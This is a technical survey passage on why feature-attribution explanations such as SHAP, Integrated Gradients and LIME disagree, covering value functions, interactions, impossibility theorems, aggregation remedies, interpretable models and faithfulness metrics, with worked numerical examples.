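Even two SHAP explanations can conflict if they use different value functions. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three, where $S$ is the set of known features and $\bar{S}$ is the set of unknown ones:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{reference}}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}})$$

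The marginal version fills in the unknown features with values from the population, ignoring the known ones. The conditional version uses only values that are likely given the known features, and the single-reference version uses the values from one baseline input $x'$. If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional versions are the same.

Now suppose that $a$ and $b$ record the same income, so they are always equal, but the model uses only $a$. Its output is $f(a, b) = a$. Incomes are standardised to average 0, and this applicant has $a = b = 1$.

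| Known features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ | 0 | 1 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 1 |

With the marginal version, $a$ adds 1 whether it enters first or second, and $b$ adds nothing, so the SHAP values are (1, 0). With the conditional version, the first feature to enter adds 1, because its value reveals the other's, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives (0.5, 0.5).

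A developer who wants to know which fields the model reads needs (1, 0). The conditional result gives half the credit to a field the model never reads, but it correctly reflects that knowing $b$ is enough to predict the output. The marginal version, however, runs the model on records where $b$ is 1 and $a$ is not. No such applicant exists, and a more complicated model's output for such a record could be arbitrary.

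Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but KernelSHAP uses the marginal version by default. TreeSHAP can either fill in features from a reference dataset or follow the proportions of training records that went down each branch of the trees. According to Sarpong and Commey, these two settings give different attributions when features are correlated, so a SHAP value reported without its value function is not fully specified. The conditional version also requires estimating how all the features depend on one another, usually with a second statistical model that may be wrong too.

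### Interacting features

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreement mainly to two sources, the treatment of interactions and the treatment of dependence between features. They illustrate both with the model

$$f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$$

$X_2$ and $X_3$ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, $X_1$ averages 0, and $X_4$ is normally distributed around whatever value $X_3$ has.

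When $X_1 = X_2 = 1$, a method that measures what $X_1$ adds when no other feature is known gives 0, because the positive and negative values of $X_2$ cancel out. A method that measures what $X_1$ adds when every other feature is known gives 3. SHAP splits the joint effect evenly and gives 1.5. Herbinger and colleagues call these the pure, full and partial effects. They prove that when two methods differ only in this respect, the gap between their answers is a weighted sum of the interactions that involve the feature, so the methods agree when there are no such interactions.

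$X_4$ does not interact with any other variable, but it carries information about $X_3$. At $X_4 = 1$, its pure effect is 2 with the marginal value function but about 2.76 with the conditional one, because a high $X_4$ makes it likely that $X_3$ is 1. A second theorem shows that this kind of gap comes entirely from the difference between the marginal and conditional distributions.

The two sources do not explain every conflict. The debt model has no interactions, and its numbers would conflict even if debt and job tenure were independent. Herbinger and colleagues define disagreement only among methods that remove features and measure the effect, which excludes the plain gradient. Their theorem about distributions compares the marginal version with the conditional one, not two different baselines.

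Their remedy is to divide the data into regions where the methods agree. In the region where $X_2 = 1$, for example, the model's first term is just $3X_1$, so the pure and full effects of $X_1$ are equal. The algorithm finds such regions with a decision tree:

1. Choose two kinds of explanation to reconcile, such as pure and full effects, or marginal and conditional ones.
2. For each possible split of the data, recompute both explanations in each part, using only the records in that part as the reference.
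3. Keep the split that leaves the least disagreement, added up over features and averaged over records.
4. Repeat within each part up to a fixed depth, then undo any splits that achieved little.

The researchers tried this on models that predict hourly bicycle rentals from ten features of the time and weather. Splitting the data into working and non-working days separated two patterns. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. A single split left 26 to 30 per cent of the original disagreement between pure and full effects on individual predictions, depending on the model. Three levels of splits, which allow up to eight regions, left 3 to 4 per cent. For marginal and conditional effects, three levels left 11 to 16 per cent.

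The two methods now nearly agree because they are answering a narrower question. An explanation of a Tuesday morning compares it with other working days instead of all days. This does not show which of the original explanations was right. Herbinger and colleagues also acknowledge that a model whose effects change smoothly may need so many regions that nobody can read the result. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) instead separates a feature's standalone effect from its interaction effects, so that a single number does not have to combine them.

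### Sampling and numerical error

The remaining cause is error in computing the quantity a method is meant to produce. Sarpong and Commey explain that when SHAP software samples random orders of the features, the variance of its estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many samples.

Integrated Gradients needs no random sampling, but software approximates its integral with a finite number of steps, and using too few can give the wrong sign. In the debt example with a baseline of zero, if the software uses the gradient at the end of each step, the result for debt after $K$ steps is $2 - 4/K$. One step gives −2, the same as gradient times input. Two steps give 0, 20 give 1.8, and 100 give 1.96. Other step rules converge faster.

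More computation removes this kind of conflict but not the others. Krishna and colleagues increased their sample sizes until the explanations settled, and still found strong disagreement. In the debt example, unlimited computing power would give more precise values for the gradient (−1) and the contribution from zero (+2), but they would still have opposite signs.

### What an attribution reveals about small changes

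An applicant who sees only the SHAP value of +2 may take it as advice to borrow more. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such inferences cannot be guaranteed to beat random guessing for flexible models.

Their user wants to know how the output behaves as one feature moves within a distance $\delta$ of its present value, and has to decide between two descriptions, such as "falling" and "rising". The user sees the attribution but cannot run the model. Specificity is the probability of correctly answering "falling" when the output falls, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly answering "rising" when it rises. Each is the figure for the model on which the user does worst. The theorem states that, whatever rule the user applies,

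$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which already meets this limit.

The result depends on four conditions. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output at the reference. Second, if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature must get the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy these two conditions. Third, the reference must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Fourth, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that follow either description inside the neighbourhood and a simple bent line outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition.

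A one-feature model shows why a user can't tell from a contribution how the model behaves near the input. With a reference of 0, the contribution of debt at $a = 2$ is the height of the curve at 2 minus its height at 0. Redrawing the curve from 0 to 1.9 can give the contribution any value without changing the curve between 1.9 and 2.1. Similarly, a curve that rises at 2 and a curve that falls there can both have a contribution of +2.

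A contribution of zero can also mislead. In the debt model, $3a - a^2$ equals 2 at both $a = 1$ and $a = 2$, so a debt of $a = 2$ contributes nothing relative to a reference of $a = 1$, even though slightly more debt would lower the score. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published analysis of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival results.

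The theorem leaves several routes open. Most attribution methods correctly describe a linear model. The plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, provided the model has a derivative there. A user who can run the model can also just try the change. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that runs the model at $n$ random points to find out whether a feature matters. It assumes that the output never changes faster than a known rate $L$. The test never raises a false alarm, and if the feature can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$, the probability of detecting this is

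$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs detect the effect of a single feature 92 per cent of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions showed what happened to a prediction when a feature moved by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images. These results are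 a strong reason not to use SHAP to advise people on what to change. The experiments did not test whether SHAP correctly divides the gap between a prediction and its reference.

The original theorem concerns what a user can infer from a single method's output, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines this inference problem in terms of how many candidate models an explanation rules out. It finds that common explanations are uninformative if the user assumes little about the model, but become informative if the user can assume that the model is simple or robust.

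### Equally accurate models with different explanations

The conflicts described so far all concern one model. A lender that trains two models on the same data may also find that both reject the same applicant, but for different reasons. Each explanation can then be correct about its own model.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* measures how often this happens. The experiment used 24 datasets and five kinds of model with default settings. Four were built from decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forests), and the fifth, logistic regression, was linear. Average accuracy ranged from 79.2 per cent for logistic regression to 82.7 per cent for XGBoost. On average, all five models predicted the same label for 68.3 per cent of test cases. For those cases, the study compared the models' SHAP rankings in pairs, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

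The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. According to the study, the reason is interactions between features. In a linear model, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, where $w_j$ is the feature's weight, so it doesn't depend on the other features' values. Trees can represent interactions, and their SHAP values then depend on several features. For COMPAS defendants whom both models rated high-risk, the leading feature was prior convictions under XGBoost and age under logistic regression.

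A second experiment was meant to rule out differences in training. On 20 datasets with identical training data, XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369, while XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. The perfect score is probably uninformative, because XGBoost does no random sampling at its default settings, so a new seed would reproduce the same model. The main experiment is a better guide to variation among tree-based models, and in it random forests correlated with the other three at only about 0.6.

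Part of the gap between trees and logistic regression may come from the explanation method. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, and these can use different value functions. Sampling error was small, with a variance of 0.007 between repeated KernelSHAP runs compared with 0.145 between models. When the study applied LIME to every model on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. The study attributes this to LIME's local linear fit, which would smooth over differences between models, but a mismatch between the two SHAP variants could also have contributed.

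The models also had to agree only on the label. One might have given a defendant a 51 per cent chance of reoffending and the other 99 per cent, and different explanations would then be unsurprising. Explanations from two neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552, hardly more than the 0.509 for a neural network and a tree-based model, which weakens the claim that the type of model is decisive. The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that agreement on a label is poor evidence of agreement on the reasons.

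The study suggests averaging the correlations over all pairs of models to score how far an individual explanation depends on the choice of model. When the average among four models was above 0.7, a fifth agreed with them 89.2 per cent of the time, compared with 34.1 per cent when it was below 0.5. The cut-offs come from the same data as these success rates, so they may work less well on other data. A low score would mean that another reasonable choice of model would have produced different reasons, although the explanation of the lender's actual model could still be correct.

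### Checking whether a disagreement is substantive

Sarpong and Commey's four-step check helps separate these causes when two methods disagree about one model. Checking that both methods explain the same output might have resolved the conflict over the bankruptcy, because every sign would be reversed if one explained the probability of denial and the other the probability of approval. Comparing references would settle the conflict between −1 and +2 in the debt example, because the plain gradient has no reference. Rerunning Integrated Gradients with more steps would reveal that a result of −2 came from using a single step. A conflict counts as substantive only if it remains after all three comparisons.

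The analyst needs to know the settings behind both explanations, and Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist asks researchers to publish them.

A disagreement can remain after the whole check without either method being wrong. Take $f = ab^2$ at $a = b = 1$, with a baseline of zero for both features and exact calculation. SHAP gives each feature 1/2, because neither has any effect without the other. Integrated Gradients gives 1/3 to $a$ and 2/3 to $b$, because the output is more sensitive to $b$ along the path from the baseline. Each method's values add up to 1, and the model does not determine how to divide a joint effect. The conflict still shows that the features interact, because the two methods would otherwise agree when given the same baseline and calculated exactly.

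## How conflicts between explanations are settled

Krishna and colleagues ran an online study with 25 people to find out how practitioners settle conflicts between explanations. Thirteen participants were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and 12 worked at US technology or finance companies. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the earlier interviews, so the two studies are not fully independent.

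### What 25 practitioners chose

Each participant compared five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS neural network's predictions. Each pair appeared as two bar charts showing the attributions of all seven features. The researchers picked cases where the two explanation methods disagreed strongly, and asked participants to assume that the model had correctly rated the defendant as high-risk. Participants who saw any disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on, or answered "it depends", and gave a reason.

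Participants favoured KernelSHAP most, choosing it in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements in which it appeared, compared with only 7.0 per cent for gradient times input. These percentages are based on few choices. The 25 participants each responded to five prompts, giving 125 responses, and each response involved two of the six methods, so each method appeared in about 42 responses on average.

The most common reason (33 per cent) was that one method was inherently better, because of its theory, stability or more recent publication. Almost as common (32 per cent) was that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better. The third most common (23 per cent) was that LIME and SHAP are the methods to use for tabular data.

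A theoretical argument for or against a method can be sound if it fits the question. One participant distrusted the plain gradient except very close to the input. That is a good reason to reject it when comparing a defendant with the average, but not when asking about a small change. Another preferred Integrated Gradients to SmoothGrad as "more rigorous" because of its axioms, but those axioms are about dividing up a difference from a baseline, which SmoothGrad does not do. Habitually using LIME and SHAP for tabular data makes sense with random forests, but the model in this study was a neural network, so the gradient methods worked on it too.

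The most quoted result comes from Krishna and colleagues, who write in their introduction that 86 per cent of participants settled disagreements with ad hoc rules or did not know how to settle them. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) repeats the figure. The percentage is based on the 14 participants who said they had met such disagreements, 12 of whom fit that description. The study had 25 participants, of whom 20 had used explanation methods in their work, and 19 of those answered the question about disagreement. Of the 14, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method or the one with the best documentation, five named no way of settling the conflict, and two would use a metric such as fidelity.

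Even if the 14 were a random sample of practitioners who meet disagreements, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 96 per cent. The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited partly through the explainable machine-learning groups of three companies. People in such groups probably know the methods better than most users, yet few of them described a procedure. The study is good evidence that experienced users had no shared way of settling conflicts, but it cannot show how common this is across the profession.

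### Choosing the explanation that looks right

Choosing between explanations by intuition favours the one that seems more plausible. One participant doubted that every feature could have contributed to a high-risk rating, and another expected prior offences and length of stay to matter. Both expectations may be reasonable, but neither was based on observing what this network did.

Suppose a network relies heavily on race, and one explanation method correctly shows this while another gives most of the weight to prior offences. A user who follows intuition keeps the second explanation and discards the only sign that the model is biased. Choosing by intuition works worst when a model behaves unexpectedly, which is when users most need an explanation.

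One participant took the opposite approach when gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and saw this as a possible sign of bias in the data. This is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove bias. The method multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, so a defendant with no prior offences gets a score of zero for that feature however much the model relies on it, unless the researchers rescaled the data.

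Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a public dispute of this kind. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the COMPAS scores with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that an approximation can match a model's outputs while using different features. In these data, COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

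A user who can run the model can test whether it uses race directly by changing only the defendant's recorded race and comparing the outputs. If the output changes, the model uses race for this defendant. If it does not, the model could still be using race indirectly, through features correlated with it. Intuition helps the user decide what to test.

### When the provider of the explanation has something to lose

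The participants in the study had no stake in which explanation was chosen. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider cases where the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposed interests. A bank that refuses a loan does not want the applicant to contest the decision successfully, yet it supplies the explanation. They contrast these cases with cooperative contexts such as debugging and scientific research, where everyone wants the most informative explanation.

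They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so the bank can offer whichever defensible explanation suits it, and the applicant cannot show that it is wrong. This ambiguity is only an inconvenience for a developer, but it gives the bank an advantage. Providers can also deliberately shape explanations.

Bordt and colleagues show how ambiguous explanations can be on standard datasets. With a common type of model, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant in the German Credit data. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. They also trained a classifier on breast-cancer records to 96 per cent accuracy, then trained the same classifier again on random labels. The SHAP explanations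 of the two were hard to tell apart, so a reader might not notice that the second model had learned nothing about cancer.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner should ignore the bank's explanations. To check that an explanation has anything to do with the model, the examiner must run the model on chosen inputs. An examiner who can do that can test the decisions directly, for example by comparing refusal rates between groups on an independent dataset. With access to the source code and training data, the examiner could also detect a faulty implementation, but could not determine which of several reasonable settings is correct.

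This argument is about who makes the choices, not about the mathematics of attribution. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs and runs them. They also concede that nobody yet knows which legal requirements an examiner could check just by running the model. The argument is weaker if someone other than the bank fixes the method and its settings before the bank makes any decisions. Those settings would still be partly arbitrary, but the bank could no longer choose between explanations after seeing them.

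### Averaging explanations

Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid choosing between explanations, and the simplest is to average them. Because the explanations use different units, analysts first rescale each set of scores to the same overall size or replace the scores with ranks.

Averaging can hide a conflict. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) gives the example of three methods that assign a feature the values $v$, $v$ and $-2v$. The average is zero, as if the feature were irrelevant, although every method gave it some weight. The paper instead proposes ranking features by absolute value, taking a weighted average of the ranks, and adding a penalty when the signs differ. The feature then keeps some importance, but a ranking by absolute value does not show whether it raises or lowers the prediction, so this procedure would not have settled the conflict over the bankruptcy.

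*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) chooses the weights of the average to improve its stability and faithfulness. In the experiments there, the combined explanation consistently outperformed the individual methods. A standard identity helps to interpret gains from averaging. For explanations $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$ with the plain average $\bar\phi$, and any target $t$,

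$$\lVert \bar\phi - t \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert \phi_m - t \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert \phi_m - \bar\phi \rVert^2$$

The subtracted last term is never negative, so the squared error of the average is never larger than the mean squared error of its members. In the debt example, the plain gradient was −1 and Integrated Gradients from zero gave +2, for an average of 0.5. Whether the right answer is −1 or +2, the average has a squared error of 2.25, compared with a mean of 4.5 for the two methods. Averaging therefore appears to help whichever answer is right, and it cannot show which one is. The value 0.5 is also not an answer to either of the original questions, about borrowing slightly more or about having borrowed at all.

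AGREE, the method of Pirie and colleagues, gives more weight to methods that fit in with the others. It needs explanations of the case in question and of a stock of other cases, and works as follows:

1. Replace every method's attributions with ranks.
2. For a pair of methods A and B, find the cases whose explanations under A are most similar to the explanation in question.
3. Measure whether those cases are also close to it under B. The alignment score is near 1 if they are.
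4. Average each method's alignment scores with the other methods to get its confidence $c_m$.
5. Combine the ranks $r_{mi}$ that the methods give to feature $i$:

$$\bar r_i = \frac{\sum_m c_m r_{mi}}{\sum_m c_m}$$

Pirie and colleagues compared AGREE with plain rank averaging on eight datasets. AGREE matched or beat the plain average on seven of them for explanations of individual predictions, but it brought no significant improvement for explanations of a whole model.

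Their test is a weak test of faithfulness. They used the combined explanation to weight the features in a separate predictor, which bases its answer on the five most similar records, and measured how well that predictor performed. An explanation can therefore score well if it names features that are useful for the task, whether or not the neural network relied on them. The confidence weighting may also give a method a low weight simply because it measures something different from the others, as when an analyst runs three methods that measure slopes and one that measures amounts.

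### Keeping only what every good model supports

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) drop contested statements instead of averaging them. They deal with conflicts between equally good models, not between explanation methods. They start with the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose error is at most $\epsilon$. They keep a feature only if its attribution has the same sign in all these models, and then rank one feature above another only if all the models agree that it matters more. The result is a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs remain undecided.

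Five neural networks trained on artificial data illustrate the idea. The formula that generated the data uses features $x_1$ and $x_2$ in identical ways and does not use $x_4$. For the chosen input, four networks ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$, and the second most accurate of the five ranked $x_1$ above $x_2$. Averaging put $x_2$ first. The partial order ranked neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ above the other, placed both above $x_3$, and omitted $x_4$ because the networks disagreed about its sign.

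Real Rashomon sets contain infinitely many models, but for some types there is no need to examine them one by one. If the model is a weighted sum of functions of single features, an attribution ranges over the set between

$$a^\top \hat\omega \pm \sqrt{\epsilon - \hat L}\,\lVert A^{-1/2} a \rVert$$

Here $\hat\omega$ holds the best-fitting weights and $\hat L$ is their average error. The vector $a$ converts weights into the attribution, and the matrix $A$, computed from the training data, widens the range for effects that the data constrain poorly. The attribution's sign is settled if the range excludes zero.

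Laberge and colleagues applied this to house prices, allowing an extra error they consider negligible. For the cheapest house, the poor overall quality and the very small first floor mattered most in all the models. The lack of a garage lowered the price predicted by the best-fitting model, but this effect did not have the same sign in every model in the set, so the partial order leaves it out. A higher tolerance admits more models and leaves fewer statements that hold across all of them, and a high enough tolerance would leave none.

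An analyst could apply the same rule to several explanation methods for one model. In the two loan lists used earlier to compare agreement measures, the analyst would keep the signs of debt and income and the ranking of debt above income, but drop age because its signs differ. The rule is cautious, but a single poor method can cause a correct statement to be discarded. The rule would also discard both −1 and +2 in the debt example, although each is the exact answer to a clear question.

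### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead of the explanations. They train a neural network both to predict well and to get similar attributions from two methods. In effect, training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\bigl[\mu\, s + (1-\mu)\, p\bigr]$$

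where $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual prediction loss, $s$ is the rank correlation between the two explanations, and $p$ is the ordinary correlation between their values. The developer sets $\lambda$, the importance of agreement, and $\mu$, the balance between the two correlations. Schwarzschild and colleagues used the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients as the pair, because training needs explanations that it can differentiate.

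On California housing data, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87 to 96 per cent for new cases. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in the training, rose from 56 to 79 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. On a dataset about electricity, the extra term reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. The networks remained more accurate than logistic regression on all three datasets tested.

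The methods might have agreed only because the explanations had become meaningless. To check this, the researchers added random features to the data. On the electricity data, LIME put at least one of these in its top five for 11.8 per cent of cases with ordinary training and 9.1 per cent with the extra term. Random rankings would do so in over 98 per cent of cases. The result is reassuring, but the test only checks whether the methods ignore useless features, not whether they divide credit correctly among useful ones.

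Training for agreement also made the networks more nearly linear. This was expected, because the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients give similar rankings when slopes barely change along the path. But near-linearity was not enough by itself, since weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small, increased linearity by a similar amount and hardly improved agreement.

Training for agreement cannot settle a conflict about a model already in use, because it replaces that model. It also makes agreement less useful as a check, since a developer who has trained for agreement should expect to find it. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test whether people make better judgements with models trained this way. The region-splitting method of Herbinger and colleagues keeps the model and explains it separately within each region of the input data.

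### Showing the contradictions

Some tools leave the conflict visible and let the user investigate it. Pirie and colleagues describe a simple version by Roy and colleagues, which colours a feature green if LIME and SHAP agree on its sign and red if they do not. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate interface for random forests, which shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side, with a row for each feature and a cell for each range of its values. A cell's colour shows the average attribution of the cases in it. A square on top shows how many of the rules extracted from the forest's trees use that range to predict the chosen class.

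On the German Credit data, all three methods and the rules linked savings below 100 Deutschmarks to bad credit risk. For the feature "other installment plans", the three methods agreed, but the rules showed the opposite association. A user who saw only the attributions would have found no conflict. The rules are not necessarily right, however. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues explain that a split deep in a tree adds to the rule count even if it affects very few cases, so a high count may not mean a large effect on predictions.

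Three specialists tried the tool on weather data. All agreed that it would help them avoid overtrusting a model, but only one agreed that they understood why the model made its prediction. The meteorologist, who had less experience with explanation methods, found it harder to relate the rules to the attributions. The interface seems better at raising doubts than at resolving them, although three people are too few to establish either. The tool also averages within cells, which can hide conflicts over individual cases.

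### Whether agreement shows correctness

Most of these remedies treat agreement between methods as evidence of reliability, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the methods could make the same mistake. Suppose two methods each get a feature's sign wrong in 20 per cent of cases. A sign on which they agree is wrong only about 6 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 20 per cent of the time if they always make the same errors, in which case the second method adds no information.

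Related explanation methods often make similar errors. KernelSHAP and occlusion, for example, both missed the slope of $\sin(\pi x)$ for the same reason. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) sorts methods into four groups by what they measure, and attributes most disagreement to those differences rather than to differences in quality. A majority vote therefore depends partly on how many methods from each group the analyst ran.

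Agreement between methods that compute the same quantity, such as two approximations of Shapley values with the same settings, mainly shows that the calculations are accurate. Agreement between methods that measure different things is more informative about the model. For example, if both the slope and the contribution relative to no debt are positive, an applicant's debt has helped the applicant so far and slightly more would help further. Schwarzschild and colleagues claim that agreement has a practical benefit, because users have less reason to worry about which method to choose. Agreement is still only evidence about the model's behaviour, and Kathirgamanathan and colleagues warn that it does not show the model to be correct, fair or causally valid.

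### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should avoid the problem by using interpretable models, whose form is restricted so that people can follow the calculation. Examples include short lists of rules and simple points systems. A simpler explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong in a tenth of cases and nobody knows which, Rudin sees no basis for trusting it in any particular case. This is a strong objection to simple stand-in models like LIME's, but a weaker one to the plain gradient, which can give the slope exactly without imitating the rest of the model.

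Rudin also rejects the common belief that interpretability costs accuracy. With tabular data and meaningful features, Rudin finds that simple and complicated models often perform about equally well. The main example is a list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
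- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The CORELS algorithm found the list by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each rule. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a rule is kept only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. A short list also gives people fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If they mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

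The comparison is weak evidence about complicated machine learning, because COMPAS is not an example of it. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The models that Krishna and colleagues trained are a better test, and their results are mixed. On the COMPAS data, the neural network whose explanations participants saw in the choice study was 73 per cent accurate, while logistic regression, a simpler model, was 75 per cent accurate. However, the random forest and the boosted trees both reached 79 per cent. On German Credit, the random forest scored 73 per cent and logistic regression 65 per cent, but there were only 200 test cases.

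Rudin would reply that such comparisons hold the data fixed, but in practice developers learn from an interpretable model and improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent, but interpreting and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that companies may earn less from a model anyone can copy. One of Rudin's proposals would ban black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

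Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge the case for interpretable models but cite the objection that they may sacrifice too much performance, especially compared with large general-purpose models. Bordt and colleagues see interpretable or otherwise constrained models as the only option for anyone unwilling to give the deployer any discretion. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested them in settings where the parties have opposed interests.

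Using interpretable models does not remove conflicts between equally good models either. The house-price models of Laberge and colleagues were sums of one-feature functions, which people can read directly, but they still differed in how the missing garage affected the predicted price.

People can disagree about the reason for a decision even when the model is fully visible. For example, the first of the three rules predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with five prior offences because of his age and sex. If he were 30, the third rule would predict arrest because of his record. Someone still has to decide whether to call his age and sex or his record the reason, but anyone who reads the rules can check both.

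## Metrics that score a single explanation

Agreement between two explanations is weak evidence that either is correct, so researchers have also developed metrics that score one explanation at a time. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications with metrics that software can compute without human participants, and sorted these metrics into 41 groups. The best-known metrics measure faithfulness or stability.

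### Faithfulness

One can treat an attribution as a forecast of how the output will change when the input changes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the error of that forecast and call it infidelity. The analyst supplies the model $f$, the input $x$, the attribution $\phi$ and a distribution of changes $I$ to subtract from the input:

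$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top \phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The forecast, $I^\top\phi$, is the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its attribution. The inner square brackets contain the actual drop in output. The best possible score is 0.

Infidelity can be computed for $f = 2a + b$ at $(1, 1)$ by setting one feature to zero at a time, choosing each with equal probability. Removing $a$ lowers the output by 2, and removing $b$ lowers it by 1. The attribution $(2, 1)$ matches both drops, so its infidelity is 0, while $(1, 2)$ is off by 1 each time, so its infidelity is 1.

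The formula treats attributions as slopes. At $(3, 1)$, the SHAP value of $a$ relative to zero is 6, which already includes the factor of 3. The formula would multiply it by 3 again and predict a drop of 18 instead of 6. The analyst has to convert such amounts into slopes first, and Yeh and colleagues advise comparing the two kinds of explanation separately.

The choice of changes largely determines which explanation scores best, as in the tests by Han and colleagues. In the earlier debt model, $3a - a^2 + b$ at $a = 2$, the plain gradient for debt was −1, while the contribution relative to no debt was +2, or +1 per unit.

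| Change in debt | Actual drop in score | Squared error of −1 | Squared error of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 1.9 | −0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.0361 |
| From 2 to 0 | 2 | 16 | 0 |

Yeh and colleagues prove that the explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on how the input is changed. The plain gradient scores lowest for tiny changes to single features, while Shapley values, once converted to slopes, score lowest when sets of features are removed with Shapley weights. An infidelity score therefore means little unless it is reported with the changes used to compute it.

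Some explanations, especially of text, only list the important words. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two metrics for such a list $R$, which Shanklin and colleagues write as

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

where $s$ is the probability of the predicted class, $x^R$ keeps only the listed words, and $x^{\setminus R}$ deletes them. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. If the listed words alone get 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05, and low scores are good. If the rest of the review gets 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.60, and high scores are good.

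A list of every word in the review gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0, so only lists of equal length are comparable. Comprehensiveness is also unreliable when a review has more than one good reason for its rating. If "superb" and "wonderful" would each be enough for a positive prediction, deleting just one barely changes the prediction, and a list that names only one scores close to zero.

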